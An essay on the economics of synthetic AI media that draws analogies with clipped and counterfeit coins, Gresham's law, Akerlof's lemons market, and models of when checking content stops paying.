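# Protecting the reliability of information against cheap synthetic content: lessons from clipped coins and recoinage

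## What clipped coins and synthetic media have in common

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model has generated or substantially altered. Convincing examples now cost almost nothing to make. People have long used appearance as a rough guide to worth. They took fluent prose as a sign that somebody had taken trouble over it, and a recording of a voice as a sign that its owner had spoken. Both inferences become less reliable as fluent prose and realistic voices become cheaper to produce. People who used silver money in seventeenth-century England had a similar problem. Whole coins, clipped coins (whose edges had been cut away) and outright forgeries circulated at the same price, and most people who took them had no practical way to tell them apart.

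The comparison can help us reason, but it proves nothing by itself. *The Long History of Fakery*, an undated essay by The Last Analogue, fits coins, print, photography and AI fakes to a single cycle: a new medium wins trust, forgers exploit it, institutions adapt late, and people fall back on meeting face to face. The essay concludes that institutions eventually adapt. They may, but a cycle built from cases that fit it cannot support a forecast. Whether a remedy for bad silver coins would also work for synthetic video depends on how each becomes unreliable.

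### Hammered silver

An English silver coin had a face value and a value as metal. A shilling counted as twelve pence, a half-crown as thirty and a crown as sixty, and a coin of full weight was supposed to contain silver worth that amount. Until the late seventeenth century, the Mint made most of these coins by hand. According to the Royal Mint Museum, a moneyer fixed one engraved die in a block of wood, laid a hand-cut blank on it, held a second die on top and hit it with a hammer. The coins were thin, uneven at the edges and not quite round.

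Clipping means shaving metal from the edge of a genuine coin and passing the coin on at full face value. An account from Queen Anne's reign (1702–1714), published by the Newton Project, explains why hammered coins were easy to clip. Moneyers took care to get the right number of coins out of each pound of silver but much less care over the weight of each one, so new coins of the same denomination already differed in weight. A clipper could trim a heavy coin to the size of a light one without making it look odd. Cutting off the corners made many coins rounder than when new. Where the hammer had set the design off-centre, clippers pared the wide margin to match the narrow one. Some people also filed the faces, since the metal varied in thickness, and by the 1690s many shillings had no trace of a stamp left.

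A clipped coin could therefore look better made than an honest one. The eye had no fixed outline to compare it with.

The same account gives figures from the tellers' books of the Excise office for five bags of coin from each year, each holding £100 at face value. Such a bag should have weighed a little over 32 pounds troy. The average bag was about 3 pounds 8 ounces short in 1686. By 1695 it was nearly 16 pounds short, about half the proper weight. Clippers mostly spared sixpences and smaller coins because the shavings were not worth the labour.

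### By tale and by weight

People can take coins by tale, counting them and accepting their face value, or by weight, weighing the metal regardless of the number of pieces. In *Of the Origin and Use of Money* (1776, on AdamSmithWorks), Adam Smith explained how counting grew out of weighing. Traders who used raw metal had to weigh it and assay it (test its purity). The earliest stamps guaranteed only purity, so the pieces still had to be weighed, and the English exchequer long took its revenue that way. Later stamps covered both faces and sometimes the edge, and were meant to guarantee weight too, so people could simply count the coins.

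Counting coins works as long as the stamp is a fair guide to how much silver they contain, but by 1695 it no longer was. Thomas Macaulay's nineteenth-century history of England, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, reports some weighings from around the country. A hundred pounds in silver coin should have weighed about 400 ounces, but it weighed 240 at Bristol, 203 at Cambridge and 116 at Oxford. The Bristol money was therefore about twice as heavy as the Oxford money, though both counted as the same sum. Macaulay thought poor people suffered most, because one class would pay them only by count and another would accept their coins only by weight.

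Economists treat accepting coins by count as a case of pooling, in which good and bad items earn the same reward because nobody tells them apart. *On the Recognizability of Money* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau, 2005) models a market with heavy and light coins in which the person receiving a coin learns its true weight only some of the time. In one possible outcome, both coins buy the same amount, which is called circulation by tale. In another, they buy different amounts, which is called circulation by weight. Circulation by weight can arise even among people who cannot see the difference, because holders of heavy coins reveal what they hold by asking for less in exchange and accepting a smaller chance of parting with the coin. When coins become hard enough to recognise, neither arrangement survives and everybody mints light ones.

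### Three ways a coinage goes bad

Clipping, counterfeiting and debasement are distinct wrongs. Counterfeiting means making a fake that appears to come from a particular issuer. In debasement, someone, usually the issuer, lowers a coin's metal content but keeps its face value the same. All three leave light or impure money in circulation, but different people commit them and different checks expose them.

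The media counterpart of clipping is a genuine recording that somebody has cut or miscaptioned. Suppose a mayor tells a meeting, "I would close the hospital only if the roof were unsafe," and a clip ends after the word "hospital". Everything in the clip is real, as everything left in a clipped shilling was real silver. The wrong is in passing off what remains as the whole, which an editor who presents an excerpt as an excerpt does not do. A shilling that has lost a third of its silver still has the other two thirds, but the mayor's sentence without its last six words may leave listeners worse informed than if they had heard nothing. A false caption has no exact equivalent in clipping, since it removes nothing, but it also relies on a genuine object and misstates its worth.

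A fabricated recording of a real person corresponds to a counterfeit coin. Its essential fault is the false claim about its origin; poor content is a common but separate problem. Bignon and Dutu (2014), in *Coin Assaying and Commodity Money*, recount that Duke Philip the Bold of Burgundy began striking imitations of English gold nobles in October 1388, and that the first issues matched the originals in weight and alloy. The Flemish authorities lowered the fineness only later. Some English forgeries were also good silver, because forgers made them from clippings. Similarly, a fake recording of a health minister reading out correct vaccination figures is still a counterfeit.

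Forgers also learned to imitate damage. According to the Newton Project's *An Account of the Debaseing the Hammerd Silver-Mony by Clipping*, people came to trust clipped coins more than large ones because they reasoned that nobody would bother to clip bad metal. Forgers promptly made base coins that looked a century old and already clipped, and these sometimes deceived even skilled judges. Someone who fabricates a recording can do the same by adding hiss, a shaking camera or heavy compression. Any sign of authenticity that people rely on will become unreliable if it is easy to fake.

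Debasement is the hardest of the three to detect from outside, because the stamp is genuine. Smith estimated that the English pound of his day contained about a third of its original silver and the French about a sixty-sixth, and he blamed rulers who used lighter coin to pay their debts. The media equivalent is a trusted publisher that fills its pages with generated text nobody has checked. The articles really do come from the publisher, so a reader who verifies only their source won't discover that they are unchecked.

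The distinction between issuer and outsider is not always clear. Medieval French mint masters had reason to strike coins below the official standard and keep the difference. Dutu and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 1385 and 1410, a mint master could expect to gain 66 percent of his net income by cheating on the weight of gold coins and 600 percent by cheating on their fineness. A mint master who did this used the king's own dies to defraud both the king and the public. A staff writer who submits unchecked generated copy as original reporting is in much the same position, and the publisher may be deceived before it misleads its readers.

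The most striking fraud does not necessarily do the most harm. In one large receipt of clipped money at the Exchequer, about 805,713 pounds by weight, coarse alloy in the forgeries accounted for a loss of about 14,853 pounds, or under two percent. By late 1695, clipping and light forgeries together had taken at least 45 percent of the value of the clipped coin in use. This ratio can't be applied to media, where no one has measured the total harm, but it is a reason to count the three wrongs separately.

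### A case that fits none of them

Suppose a local news site publishes a daily weather bulletin that an AI model writes from official station readings. The site discloses this at the top, and the figures are right. Nobody has cut down a genuine article and passed it off as whole, and the site doesn't misstate who wrote the bulletin. As long as the bulletin stays accurate, the site also meets the standard it led readers to expect.

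The closest parallel in the history of money may be the trader's token. A nineteenth-century article at Dickens Journals Online describes how a shortage of small change led English shopkeepers to issue pieces of cheap metal, which were common in London from the reign of Henry VIII. The traders did not intend to deceive anyone, and the system was fair as long as each issuer would take the pieces back at the same value. A lead token's worth depended on the shopkeeper's promise rather than on its metal, much as the bulletin's worth depends on the site's willingness to stand behind its figures.

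So "synthetic" describes how something was made, not a fault in it. The bulletin becomes counterfeit if another site removes the label and adds a real meteorologist's name, and it becomes debased if the publisher quietly stops checking the numbers. Accurate AI text with no label is harder to classify, because it deceives only readers who take the missing label as a promise of human work, and readers differ on that.

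### Why people accept without checking

People accept both coins and media without full inspection, because inspecting them takes more effort than a single exchange justifies. Smith's example was a poor man buying a farthing's worth of goods, who would find it absurd to weigh the farthing. Testing purity took even more work. A money changer rubbed the coin on a touchstone and compared the streak with those from needles of known fineness. The surer test required melting a sample, so people kept it for large payments. Someone scrolling past a photograph has as little reason to check it as the poor man had to weigh his farthing, but an editor about to put it on a front page has more reason, like a merchant with a chest of silver.

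Let *p* be the chance that an item is bad, *L* the loss from accepting a bad one, and *c* the verification cost, which is the cost of finding out whether a particular item is what it seems to be. A reliable check is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose one shilling in four is short by three pence of silver. The expected loss is three farthings, or three-quarters of a penny, per coin, so a trader who values the time and trouble of weighing a coin at a penny will not weigh it.

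Even this overstates the motive to check. A trader who can pass the light shilling on at face value loses nothing by taking it, so for that trader *L* is close to zero, however much the coinage as a whole is losing. A person who forwards a false clip is also unlikely to suffer for its being false. Macaulay similarly observed that each act of clipping did little harm but the total was ruinous, and that juries that saw only the single act were unwilling to convict.

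Bignon and Dutu point out that clipping remained common even though assaying was available and affordable, so costly inspection can't be the whole explanation. In their model, people also clipped coins because some were worth too much for the purchases they wanted to make, and cutting them down made them more useful. Better testing doesn't remove that motive, and it can leave some people worse off. Once holders of good coins can certify them, anyone left with a bad one can buy less with it, and in some versions of the model those losses outweigh the gains. That calculation counts everyone's consumption equally, including that of people who knew their coin was bad, so it doesn't necessarily settle what a society should want. Still, some of the people who lose from certification took their bad coins in good faith.

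### Where the comparison fails

People can copy information without using it up. A clipper had to work on each coin separately, and the coin permanently lost the silver he removed. One fabricated video can reach millions of people without further work by its maker, and the original of a doctored recording may survive intact. Copying also helps the defence, because one careful check of a video applies to every identical copy, whereas people had to weigh each shilling separately. The check helps only those viewers who learn the result.

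A clipped crown paid as much of a tax or debt as a whole one, because the state accepted both on equal terms. Gresham's law, that cheap money drives out dear money when the two exchange at the same price, depends on a condition like this. But no law requires readers to trust a rumour as much as a court record.

England had a legal standard of weight and fineness for its coins, and its government could order a recoinage, in which worn or corrupted coins were withdrawn and replaced with coins of a known standard, as it did in 1696. Information has many producers and no common unit, and nobody can recall the world's old photographs and reissue them.

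**Truth.** A statement can be true even if it is anonymous, and a respected office can sign one that is wrong. A coin's metal value did not depend on its maker either, and the first Flemish nobles were as good as the English ones. But people could determine that value from the coin alone, using scales and a touchstone. Examining a file cannot completely settle whether a statement in it is true, because that depends on the world outside the file.

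### Provenance, watermarks and detectors

Provenance is who or what made a piece of content, when, and what anyone has changed since. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the maker of a generating system adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. A detector is software that estimates whether content is AI-generated, with or without the help of a watermark.

Watermarks, detectors and provenance records all concern where content came from and how it was made, so using them is more like examining a coin's stamp than weighing its metal. A watermark check or a detector would find nothing in the clip of the mayor, because no AI model was involved in making it. A full provenance record could at least show that the original recording continued for another six words.

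## What Gresham's law says and when it holds

If a baker would give the same bread for a clipped shilling as for a whole one, it made sense for anyone holding both to spend the clipped one and keep the extra silver. When enough people do this, full-weight coins become scarce in trade. Economists call this tendency Gresham's law, often stated as "bad money drives out good".

The idea behind Gresham's law is much older than the name. Mundell (1998), in *Uses and Abuses of Gresham's Law in the History of Money*, found it in Aristophanes' *The Frogs*, from 405 BC, where Athenians keep their best coins out of use and spend brass ones. Nicholas Oresme, a fourteenth-century French bishop, stated it clearly in a treatise on money. Thomas Gresham (1519–1579), an English merchant and the Crown's agent in Antwerp, wrote to Elizabeth I at her accession in 1558 that the debasement begun by Henry VIII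 had sent the country's fine gold abroad. Three hundred years later, the economist Henry Dunning Macleod named the law after him. Selgin, in *Gresham's Law*, quotes Gresham as telling the queen that good and bad coin cannot circulate together. That claim is too strong, and Mundell, who attributes it to Macleod, calls it a glaring error.

### Cheap and dear

Mundell thinks the popular version is false. When people could choose their money, they usually chose strong currencies over weak ones. Merchants across medieval Europe used Florentine florins and Venetian ducats because these were among the best coins available, and sterling and the dollar later became international currencies for similar reasons. Selgin gives the example of private mints in gold-rush California. Their coins were not legal tender (money that a creditor cannot lawfully refuse), so people could turn down any they distrusted.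 The mints that made good coins prospered, and the less reputable ones failed.

Mundell corrects Gresham's law to say that cheap money drives out dear money if they exchange for the same price. The two kinds must have equal value for some purposes and unequal value for others. A worn drachma and a new one bought the same goods in Athens, but the new one was worth more to a silversmith or a foreign merchant, so spending it at home wasted the extra value.

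*The Tale of Gresham's Law* (Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau, 2005) gives an example. Coin B contains 90 percent as much silver as coin A, the mint will make either coin from any silver people bring, and the law requires people to accept each as one dollar. Ten A coins contain enough silver for about 11.1 B coins (10 ÷ 0.9). Someone who melts ten A coins and takes the silver to the mint therefore gets eleven B coins and a little leftover silver, turning ten dollars into eleven. If people could instead trade one A coin for 1.11 B coins, melting it would bring no profit.

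However, a difference in silver content is not enough by itself to make melting profitable, because the mint charges for making new coins. If it kept a tenth of the silver, the ten A coins would yield exactly ten B coins, and nobody would have a reason to melt them. Chicago Fed's *Lessons from the history of money* explains that the price level matters too, because it determines whether a coin is worth more as money or as metal.

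Even when the better coins have a more profitable use, some of them may stay in circulation. Mundell's argument concerns the total amount of money that people want to hold. Suppose a town needs $1,000 in coin at current prices and has 700 good coins and 300 bad ones, each with a face value of $1. All of them stay in use, since the town would run short without the good coins. If the government then spends another 200 bad coins into circulation, people have more money than they want to hold. They export, hoard or melt 200 good coins, which leaves the town with 500 of each. The last good coin leaves circulation only when there are 1,000 bad ones, and issuing any more raises prices. In practice the good coins may go sooner, because people who see what is coming start hoarding them.

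The two examples differ in who controls the supply of B coins. In the town, B coins are scarce until the government issues more. If the mint makes them for anyone who brings silver, people can keep turning A coins into B coins as long as it is profitable.

England ran something close to a test of Gresham's law in Gresham's lifetime. *After the debasement (1544-51)* (Li, 2025) reports that Henry VIII and Edward VI cut the silver in their coins by about 83 percent in eight years. In August 1551 the government halved the face value of the base coins, and in October it began issuing fine coins again. For the same face value, most of the base coins then had about 90 percent as much silver as the new ones, but the worst, issued in April 1551, had only about 45 percent.

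In January 1559 Thomas Stanley, a senior mint official, estimated that about £100,000 of Edward's fine gold and silver was still in the country, out of roughly £145,000 struck. This conflicts with several historians' claim that the fine coins vanished almost as soon as they left the mint. Stanley put the fine money from Mary's reign at £370,000 and the base silver at £1.2 million. Li (2009), in *After the Great Debasement, 1544-51*, compared the surviving coins with the mint's output, looked at exchange rates with Antwerp, and concluded that Gresham's law had been "rather ineffective". Stanley's figures are only estimates, but they are strong evidence that good and bad money could circulate together.

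### Why unequal coins keep the same price

Mundell's version of the law depends on the two coins exchanging at the same price, and Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, doubted that they would. If a mint swapped good coins, which contain more silver, for bad ones at one for one, traders would bring it bad coins, take away good ones, have the silver struck into more bad coins, and repeat this until the mint was ruined. A ruler could try to force private traders to use the official rate, but Rolnick and Weber doubted that any ruler had the power. They expected people to use a market rate, with good money at a premium or bad money at a discount.

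They attributed the disappearance of some good coins to the trouble of paying a premium on them. A ten percent premium on a twenty-dollar coin is two dollars, which is easy to pay, but on a five-cent coin it is half a cent, and there may be no coin that small. So they predicted that undervalued small change would tend to disappear, while undervalued large coins would stay in use at a premium.

Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, replied that the law holds even if nobody offers to swap the coins at the official rate, as long as people risk punishment for treating them differently. Legal-tender laws with real penalties put buyers and sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

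An invented bakery shows how this can happen. The silver in an A coin is worth 100 cents and the silver in a B coin 90 cents. A loaf costs the baker 8 cents to make and is worth 12 cents to the customer. The law forbids separate prices for the two coins, so the baker must decide before seeing the coin whether to sell ten loaves for a dollar or nine. Their gains, in cents, are:

| | Ten loaves for a dollar | Nine loaves for a dollar |
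|---|---|---|
| Customer pays with A | Customer 20, baker 20 | Customer 8, baker 28 |
| Customer pays with B | Customer 30, baker 10 | Customer 18, baker 18 |

The customer does better paying with the B coin whether the baker sells him nine loaves or ten, and the baker does better selling nine whichever coin he receives. So the customer pays with the B coin, the baker sells nine loaves, and each gains 18 cents. Both would have gained 20 cents if the customer had paid with an A coin and received ten loaves. If the baker can spend B coins elsewhere at face value, he has less reason to raise his price, but the customer still has reason to spend B coins first.

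While Henry VIII and Edward VI were debasing the coinage, Parliament banned people from giving or taking any coin above its proclaimed value. Offenders could face fines, prison and the loss of the money. During the French Revolution, the government threatened to execute people who took its paper notes, the assignats, at less than face value, and the notes displaced silver and gold coins. Florence, by contrast, let people price its gold florin as they liked, and the coin stayed in circulation.

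But rulers could not always enforce their official rates. Dutu and colleagues quote the French monetary court, which admitted in 1577 that the king had been forced to raise the official value of coins to match the value people already gave them. This supports Rolnick and Weber's doubts about enforcement, though it doesn't show that every law setting the value of coins failed.

Selgin also objects to their evidence. The early statements of the law were about debased coins, but they relied on cases involving gold and silver together, or paper money. One of their examples was California during and after the Civil War, where gold stayed in use and federal paper dollars (greenbacks) passed at a discount. Selgin points out that the local authorities refused to enforce the legal-tender law, so people could price the notes as they saw fit. Greenfield and Rockoff re-examined Rolnick and Weber's American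 cases and, according to Li, found that bad money had driven out good.

Selgin's best argument, I think it fair to say of the exchange as a whole, is about direction.

The difficulty of paying a premium could drive either good or bad money out of circulation, depending on which one people use to state prices, so it is a poor explanation for the many cases in which bad money drove out good. His own account also cannot explain good coins disappearing where no authority punished people for pricing them differently.

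Selgin and Mundell disagree about how widely the law applies. Mundell applies it to banknotes that replaced gold, since people choose the cheapest way of paying. Selgin says that holders regarded a note they could exchange for gold on demand as being as good as gold, so no bad money was involved. He thinks the law describes an unintended effect of forcing people to treat money they think inferior as equal to better money. Mundell's version covers many more cases, but it is little more than the claim that people prefer cheaper means to the same end.

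### When people cannot tell the coins apart

Coins can also pass at the same price because the people taking them cannot see the difference. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near the mint of her rival, the Count of Flanders, to strike copies of his coins with slightly less metal. The Count's monetary officer complained that simple people were already mistaking the lighter pennies for the heavier ones. Dutu's *Moneychangers, Private Information and Gresham's Law in Late Medieval Europe* says that the heavier coins soon disappeared.

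In *A Model of Commodity Money, With Applications to Gresham's Law* (1997), Weber and Velde worked out what can happen in such a market. They published the final version with Randall Wright in 1999. Buyers and sellers meet in pairs. Each buyer has one coin, light or heavy, and knows which it is, but the seller recognises it only some of the time. Holding a coin brings a small benefit in proportion to its weight, so a buyer must decide whether the goods on offer are worth more than keeping the coin.

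Suppose a recognised heavy coin buys a quantity *h* of goods, a recognised light coin buys *l*, and *s* is the share of heavy coins among those that buyers will offer to a seller who cannot tell the two apart. That seller gives the average, *q* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *l*. If *h* is ten loaves, *l* is nine and half the coins are heavy, every unrecognised coin buys nine and a half loaves. The holder of a heavy coin loses half a loaf by spending it with this seller, and the holder of a light coin gains half a loaf.

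Impatient holders of heavy coins may accept the loss, and then both kinds circulate by count. More patient holders keep their heavy coins until they meet a seller who recognises them. Sellers who cannot tell the coins apart then see only light ones and give nine loaves for each. George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. Weber and Velde found that both coins, only one or neither may circulate, depending on conditions, so imperfect recognition does not always drive out good money.

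People can hold back good coins only if they can tell which ones are good. Dutu argues that in the Middle Ages those who could were often moneychangers, who could weigh apparently identical coins, pay out the light ones and melt the rest. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century jurist, accused them of this, and Copernicus made a similar complaint about goldsmiths in 1526. In early fifteenth-century Burgundy, ordinary merchants joined in once the differences between coins became more widely known. One father and son confessed to picking out their best pennies and taking them to the mint for profit. Dutu warns that contemporaries blamed moneychangers for many evils, and notes that the historian Raymond de Roover thought the practice uncommon in Bruges because the risks were too high.

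In Rome between 1184 and 1210, open information and free pricing kept the better of two coins in circulation for a time. The Provins penny, from France, circulated alongside a local imitation with slightly less metal. The gap was under four percent, everyone knew about it, and no law fixed the exchange rate. Both coins stayed in use for some years at different prices. By 1190, however, two Provins pennies cost three Roman ones, a much bigger difference than the metal justified, and the Provins penny eventually disappeared. Dutu attributes this to speculation.

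### Better recognition and certified coins

If poor recognition causes the trouble, making coins easier to recognise should help. Dutu and colleagues tested this in a model that, unlike Weber and Velde's, lets people choose whether to mint light or heavy coins. Both weights are useful in this model because some buyers want to make larger purchases than others. Welfare rises as recognition improves, whether the coins pass by weight or by tale, and falls if recognition becomes so poor that people stop minting heavy coins.

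Checking coins costs money, though. According to Li, a balance with a set of coin weights cost between 37 and 54 pence in Elizabeth's reign. That was five to eight days' wages for a master mason at the 1550s rate of about 7 pence a day. The balance could not measure purity, and a touchstone could measure it only to within two or three percentage points.

*Moneychangers and Commodity Money* (Bignon and Dutu, 2006) extends Weber and Velde's model with experts who certify coins for a fee. Only holders of heavy coins would pay for a certificate, and only if the fee is less than what they expect to gain from sellers who would not otherwise recognise the coin. If most sellers can already recognise the coin, a certificate is not worth buying.

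Whether certification helps society depends on what people were doing before. If they were hoarding heavy coins, welfare rises when they switch to certifying those coins and trading them. If both coins were already passing by tale, welfare falls, because holders of light coins no longer get the average price and holders of heavy coins must pay the fee. People in the model also prefer a reliable average price to a chance of getting either more or less.

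This second result seems to conflict with the finding that better recognition raises welfare even when coins pass by tale, probably because the models differ in two ways. Bignon and Dutu charge for recognition and fix the number of heavy coins, while Dutu and colleagues make recognition free and let people respond by minting different coins. So a certificate is more likely to be worthwhile if it is cheap and encourages people to make good coins or spend ones they would otherwise have held back.

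Governments can also mark coins themselves. During Elizabeth's recoinage, the Earl of Bedford complained that uneducated people could not tell the base coins of 50 percent silver from those of 25 percent. The government had already valued the better coins at fourpence halfpenny and the worse at twopence farthing. Officers went out to the counties and stamped a portcullis on the better coins and a greyhound on the worse to show which value applied.

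### Conditions to check

Good items are likely to disappear from use when all of these are true:

1. **Same reward.** Good and bad items earn the same in at least one important use. This may be because people face penalties for treating them differently, cannot tell them apart, or find a separate price too much trouble.
2. **A better alternative.** Using the good item there means giving up something more valuable, such as its worth as metal or its price abroad.
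3. **Knowledge.** At least some of the people who make, hold or spend the items know which ones are good.
4. **Enough bad items.** There are enough bad items to replace some of the good ones. They can replace all of them only if they can meet the whole demand.
5. **Worth the trouble.** The gain from holding back, exporting or melting the good item is greater than the cost of doing so.

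## Whether the law carries over to information

The argument that cheap AI content will drive out good work resembles Gresham's law. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives one of the more careful versions. "Human temporal learning" is the paper's term for the knowledge a person builds up by working on problems over a long time. In plain terms, the argument has five steps:

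1. Generated work looks like careful work.
2. Checking which is which costs more than it returns.
3. So both earn the same reward.
4. So people whose work is costly to make stop making it.
5. So average quality falls.

In this argument, careful producers stop producing good work, whereas people held back full-weight coins to use elsewhere. The argument is therefore closer to Akerlof's theory in "The Market for Lemons", in which owners of good used cars leave the market because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

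### Used cars and good coins

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a hypothetical market in which each owner knows how good his car is but buyers don't. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000 for one. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them, and the cars still for sale are again worth only three-quarters of the price to buyers. No cars are sold, even though buyers would value them more than their owners do.

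Akerlof called this a modified form of Gresham's law. He explained that good and bad cars sell at the same price because the buyer cannot tell them apart, whereas with coins both buyer and seller presumably can. The Brabant pennies of the 1390s show that coin users could not always tell either, so the two mechanisms overlap, but their remedies differ. Better inspection helps when buyers cannot tell good from bad, but if everyone can tell and the price is still the same, it changes nothing until people are free to pay different prices.

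A news feed has both problems. Readers often cannot distinguish a generated post from a careful one, and a platform that pays by the view would pay the same rate for both even if readers could always tell them apart. Cao notes that YouTube says disclosing AI-generated material does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Viewers may still avoid videos that disclose it, so those videos may earn less in total even at the same rate per view.

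A scholarly journal is more like the used-car market. The author knows how much work went into a paper, but the editor can find out only by using a reviewer's time. Authors have little reason to hold back a finished paper, since an unpublished one does nothing for them. The journal is more likely to lose slow studies because researchers decide not to begin them.

The publisher of a paywalled newspaper archive knows how good the archive is, and subscribers pay because they have a fair idea too. Among subscribers, this is the opposite of Gresham's law. People can pay more for the better item, as they could for the Florentine florin, and it keeps selling. However, the paywall still removes the archive from the open web.

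### What it means to hoard information

Hoarding a silver crown takes it out of trade, but a publisher can put an article behind a paywall and still sell it to a million subscribers. Hoarding information therefore means shutting some people or machines out of it while still being able to use it oneself.

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models publishers deciding whether to let AI search engines read their pages. These engines answer questions directly, so fewer people visit the sites that supplied the answers. Suppose the best possible site earns 10 from search visitors if it stays open and the engine sends them all on, or 6 from subscriptions and licences if it shuts the engine out. A site half as good earns half as much either way, but shutting the engine out costs every site 2. If the engine keeps 80 percent of the value of the visits, the best site earns 2 by staying open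 and 4, after that cost, by closing. A site half as good earns 1 either way, so all better sites close and the rest stay open. No site closes until the engine keeps more than 60 percent.

Peyronnet points out that this is not the lemons problem, since everyone can see how good each site is. It isn't quite Gresham's law either, because better sites earn more than worse ones whether they stay open or not, so they don't leave because they are paid the same. They leave because they have more to gain elsewhere and leaving costs them no more than it costs other sites.

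Publishers' behaviour so far fits this pattern. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared how news sites use robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may read. It covered 3,369 sites that the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable and 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites that had the file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023. Crawlers can ignore the file, though, and a site that bars them may still be free to human readers.

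Some publishers also block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from it. Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites were doing so, and Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) cites a Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit its access. The comparison with coins fits better here than it usually does, because a page is lost for good, like a melted coin, if the publisher deletes it and nobody else has saved a copy.

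### When checking stops paying

Cao's model starts with whoever rewards work, such as an editor, a funder or a platform. Some work draws on long human learning and some relies mainly on generative tools, though people making either kind may use AI. Let *q_H* and *q_L* be the value to the editor of the first and second kinds, with Δ*q* = *q_H* − *q_L*. Let *c_v* be the cost of checking one item, and let *g* measure how reliably a check tells the two kinds apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Checking is worthwhile when *g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c_v*.

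Suppose careful work is worth 100, generated work is worth 20 and a check costs 10. The gap in worth is 80, so when *g* is 0.5 a check returns 40, well above its cost. If better generators bring *g* down to 0.1, a check returns only 8 and the editor stops checking. The break-even value of *g* is 0.125.

So generated work doesn't have to be a perfect imitation. Cao grants that it may be feasible to check any single item thoroughly, for example by following up its citations or auditing its methods, but claims that nobody can check them all this way.

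But small changes could start the checking again. In the example, a tool that cut the cost of a check from 10 to 8 would be enough. So would a penalty of 20 for accepting a bad item, which would raise the stakes from 80 to 100. Cao gives the example of lawyers, who still check because courts have punished some of them for filing citations that an AI model invented.

Unlike the rule for when to weigh a shilling, this formula has no term for how common the bad items are. Cao includes that term in the full version of the model and drops it to make different fields easier to compare, but it can change the result. Suppose an editor can always fill the page with agency copy worth 60, so that accepting a careful article gains 40 and accepting a generated one loses 40. A perfectly reliable check takes effort worth 10. If one submission in ten is generated, checking saves the editor 4 on average,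 so it isn't worthwhile. If half are generated, it saves 20. If nine in ten are generated, an editor who didn't check would reject everything, so checking gains only 4, by finding the occasional good article. A moderate share of generated work therefore gives people more reason to check, and they give up only when good work becomes too rare to be worth looking for.

Editors also consider only their own gain from a check, although researchers who later rely on the article gain too. Cao observes that checking may therefore stop while it is still worthwhile for everyone taken together.

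### When careful producers leave

An editor who doesn't check submissions can reward only their average quality. In Cao's model, that reward is λ*q_H* + (1 − λ)*q_L*, where λ is the share of submissions that are careful work, and *q_H* and *q_L* are the values of careful and careless work. If these values are 100 and 20, the reward is 20 + 80λ, and a careful producer with costs of 50 breaks even when λ is 0.375. Below that he loses money and leaves, which lowers λ and cuts the reward for everyone left.

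When producers' costs differ, the departure of some can cause others to leave. Suppose 100 careful producers submit one item each, with costs spread evenly from 40 to 80, and 100 generated items arrive. The reward is 60, so the half with higher costs leave. Careful work is now a third of the total, and the reward drops to about 47, which covers the costs of only about 17 careful producers. Once the others leave, the reward falls to about 32, which is below the lowest cost, so the last 17 leave too.

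But this happens only if there is enough generated work. If all 100 careful producers had costs of 50, they would stay until about 167 generated items arrived. If they used AI to cut their costs to 30 without losing quality, they could stay until careful work was only an eighth of the total. Cao considers the objection that such productivity gains will offset the damage, but answers that they don't help a system whose reviewers cannot keep up with the extra volume. That is a fair point about reviewers, but lower costs would still let some careful producers stay.

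The formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that editors pay what the average item is worth to them. Cao also writes that careful producers must compete on price with work that costs almost nothing to make. That competition would push the reward below the average value, towards the cost of generating text. Freelance copywriters may well face this pressure, but academic authors don't, because journals do not choose the cheapest paper.

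Average quality is also a poor measure of harm, because it falls when generated work arrives even if no careful writers leave. If careful articles score 100 for quality and generated ones score 20, adding 900 generated articles to 100 careful ones lowers the average from 100 to 28, but all the careful articles remain. Readers are worse off only if they can no longer find the careful articles, or if the people who wrote them stop writing.

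### Crowded attention and lost visits

The economist Joshua Gans worries mainly about how hard it is to find good work. He welcomes cheap tools that let more people make images, music and films, and he has little sympathy for established creators who complain about the competition. But attention is limited, and he argues that lower costs help bad content more than good, because high costs mostly kept out the bad. If a scam letter brings in one cent on average and a plumber's advertisement brings in a dollar, a fifty-cent stamp stops the scammer but not the plumber. Free email lets both through.

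High costs also kept out writers with small audiences, such as a local historian with forty readers, so they were never a precise filter. Gans predicts decline only if nothing better replaces that filter. He thinks software has largely cleaned up email but has done less for phone calls. He also thinks readers have long coped with fake news by choosing outlets they trust.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, assume a similar imbalance in production costs, with AI able to largely replace people in low-quality work but only assist them in high-quality work. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the cost of a junk article and 10 percent of the cost of an investigation, halving the price of AI makes the junk about 40 percent cheaper and the investigation about 5 percent cheaper. In their model, cheaper AI therefore leads to more junk and makes society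 worse off. Producers ignore the harm that junk does, the platform may profit from promoting it, and readers check too little because much of the benefit of checking goes to others.

They also ran a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. Low-quality content took about 57 percent of attention when AI was expensive and 95 percent when it was cheap. The effect on welfare was much less clear, with a correlation of only 0.167 between the cost of AI and welfare. The simulation uses the same assumption about production as the theory, so it cannot show that the assumption is true. If AI can also replace people in high-quality work, there is much less reason to expect decline.

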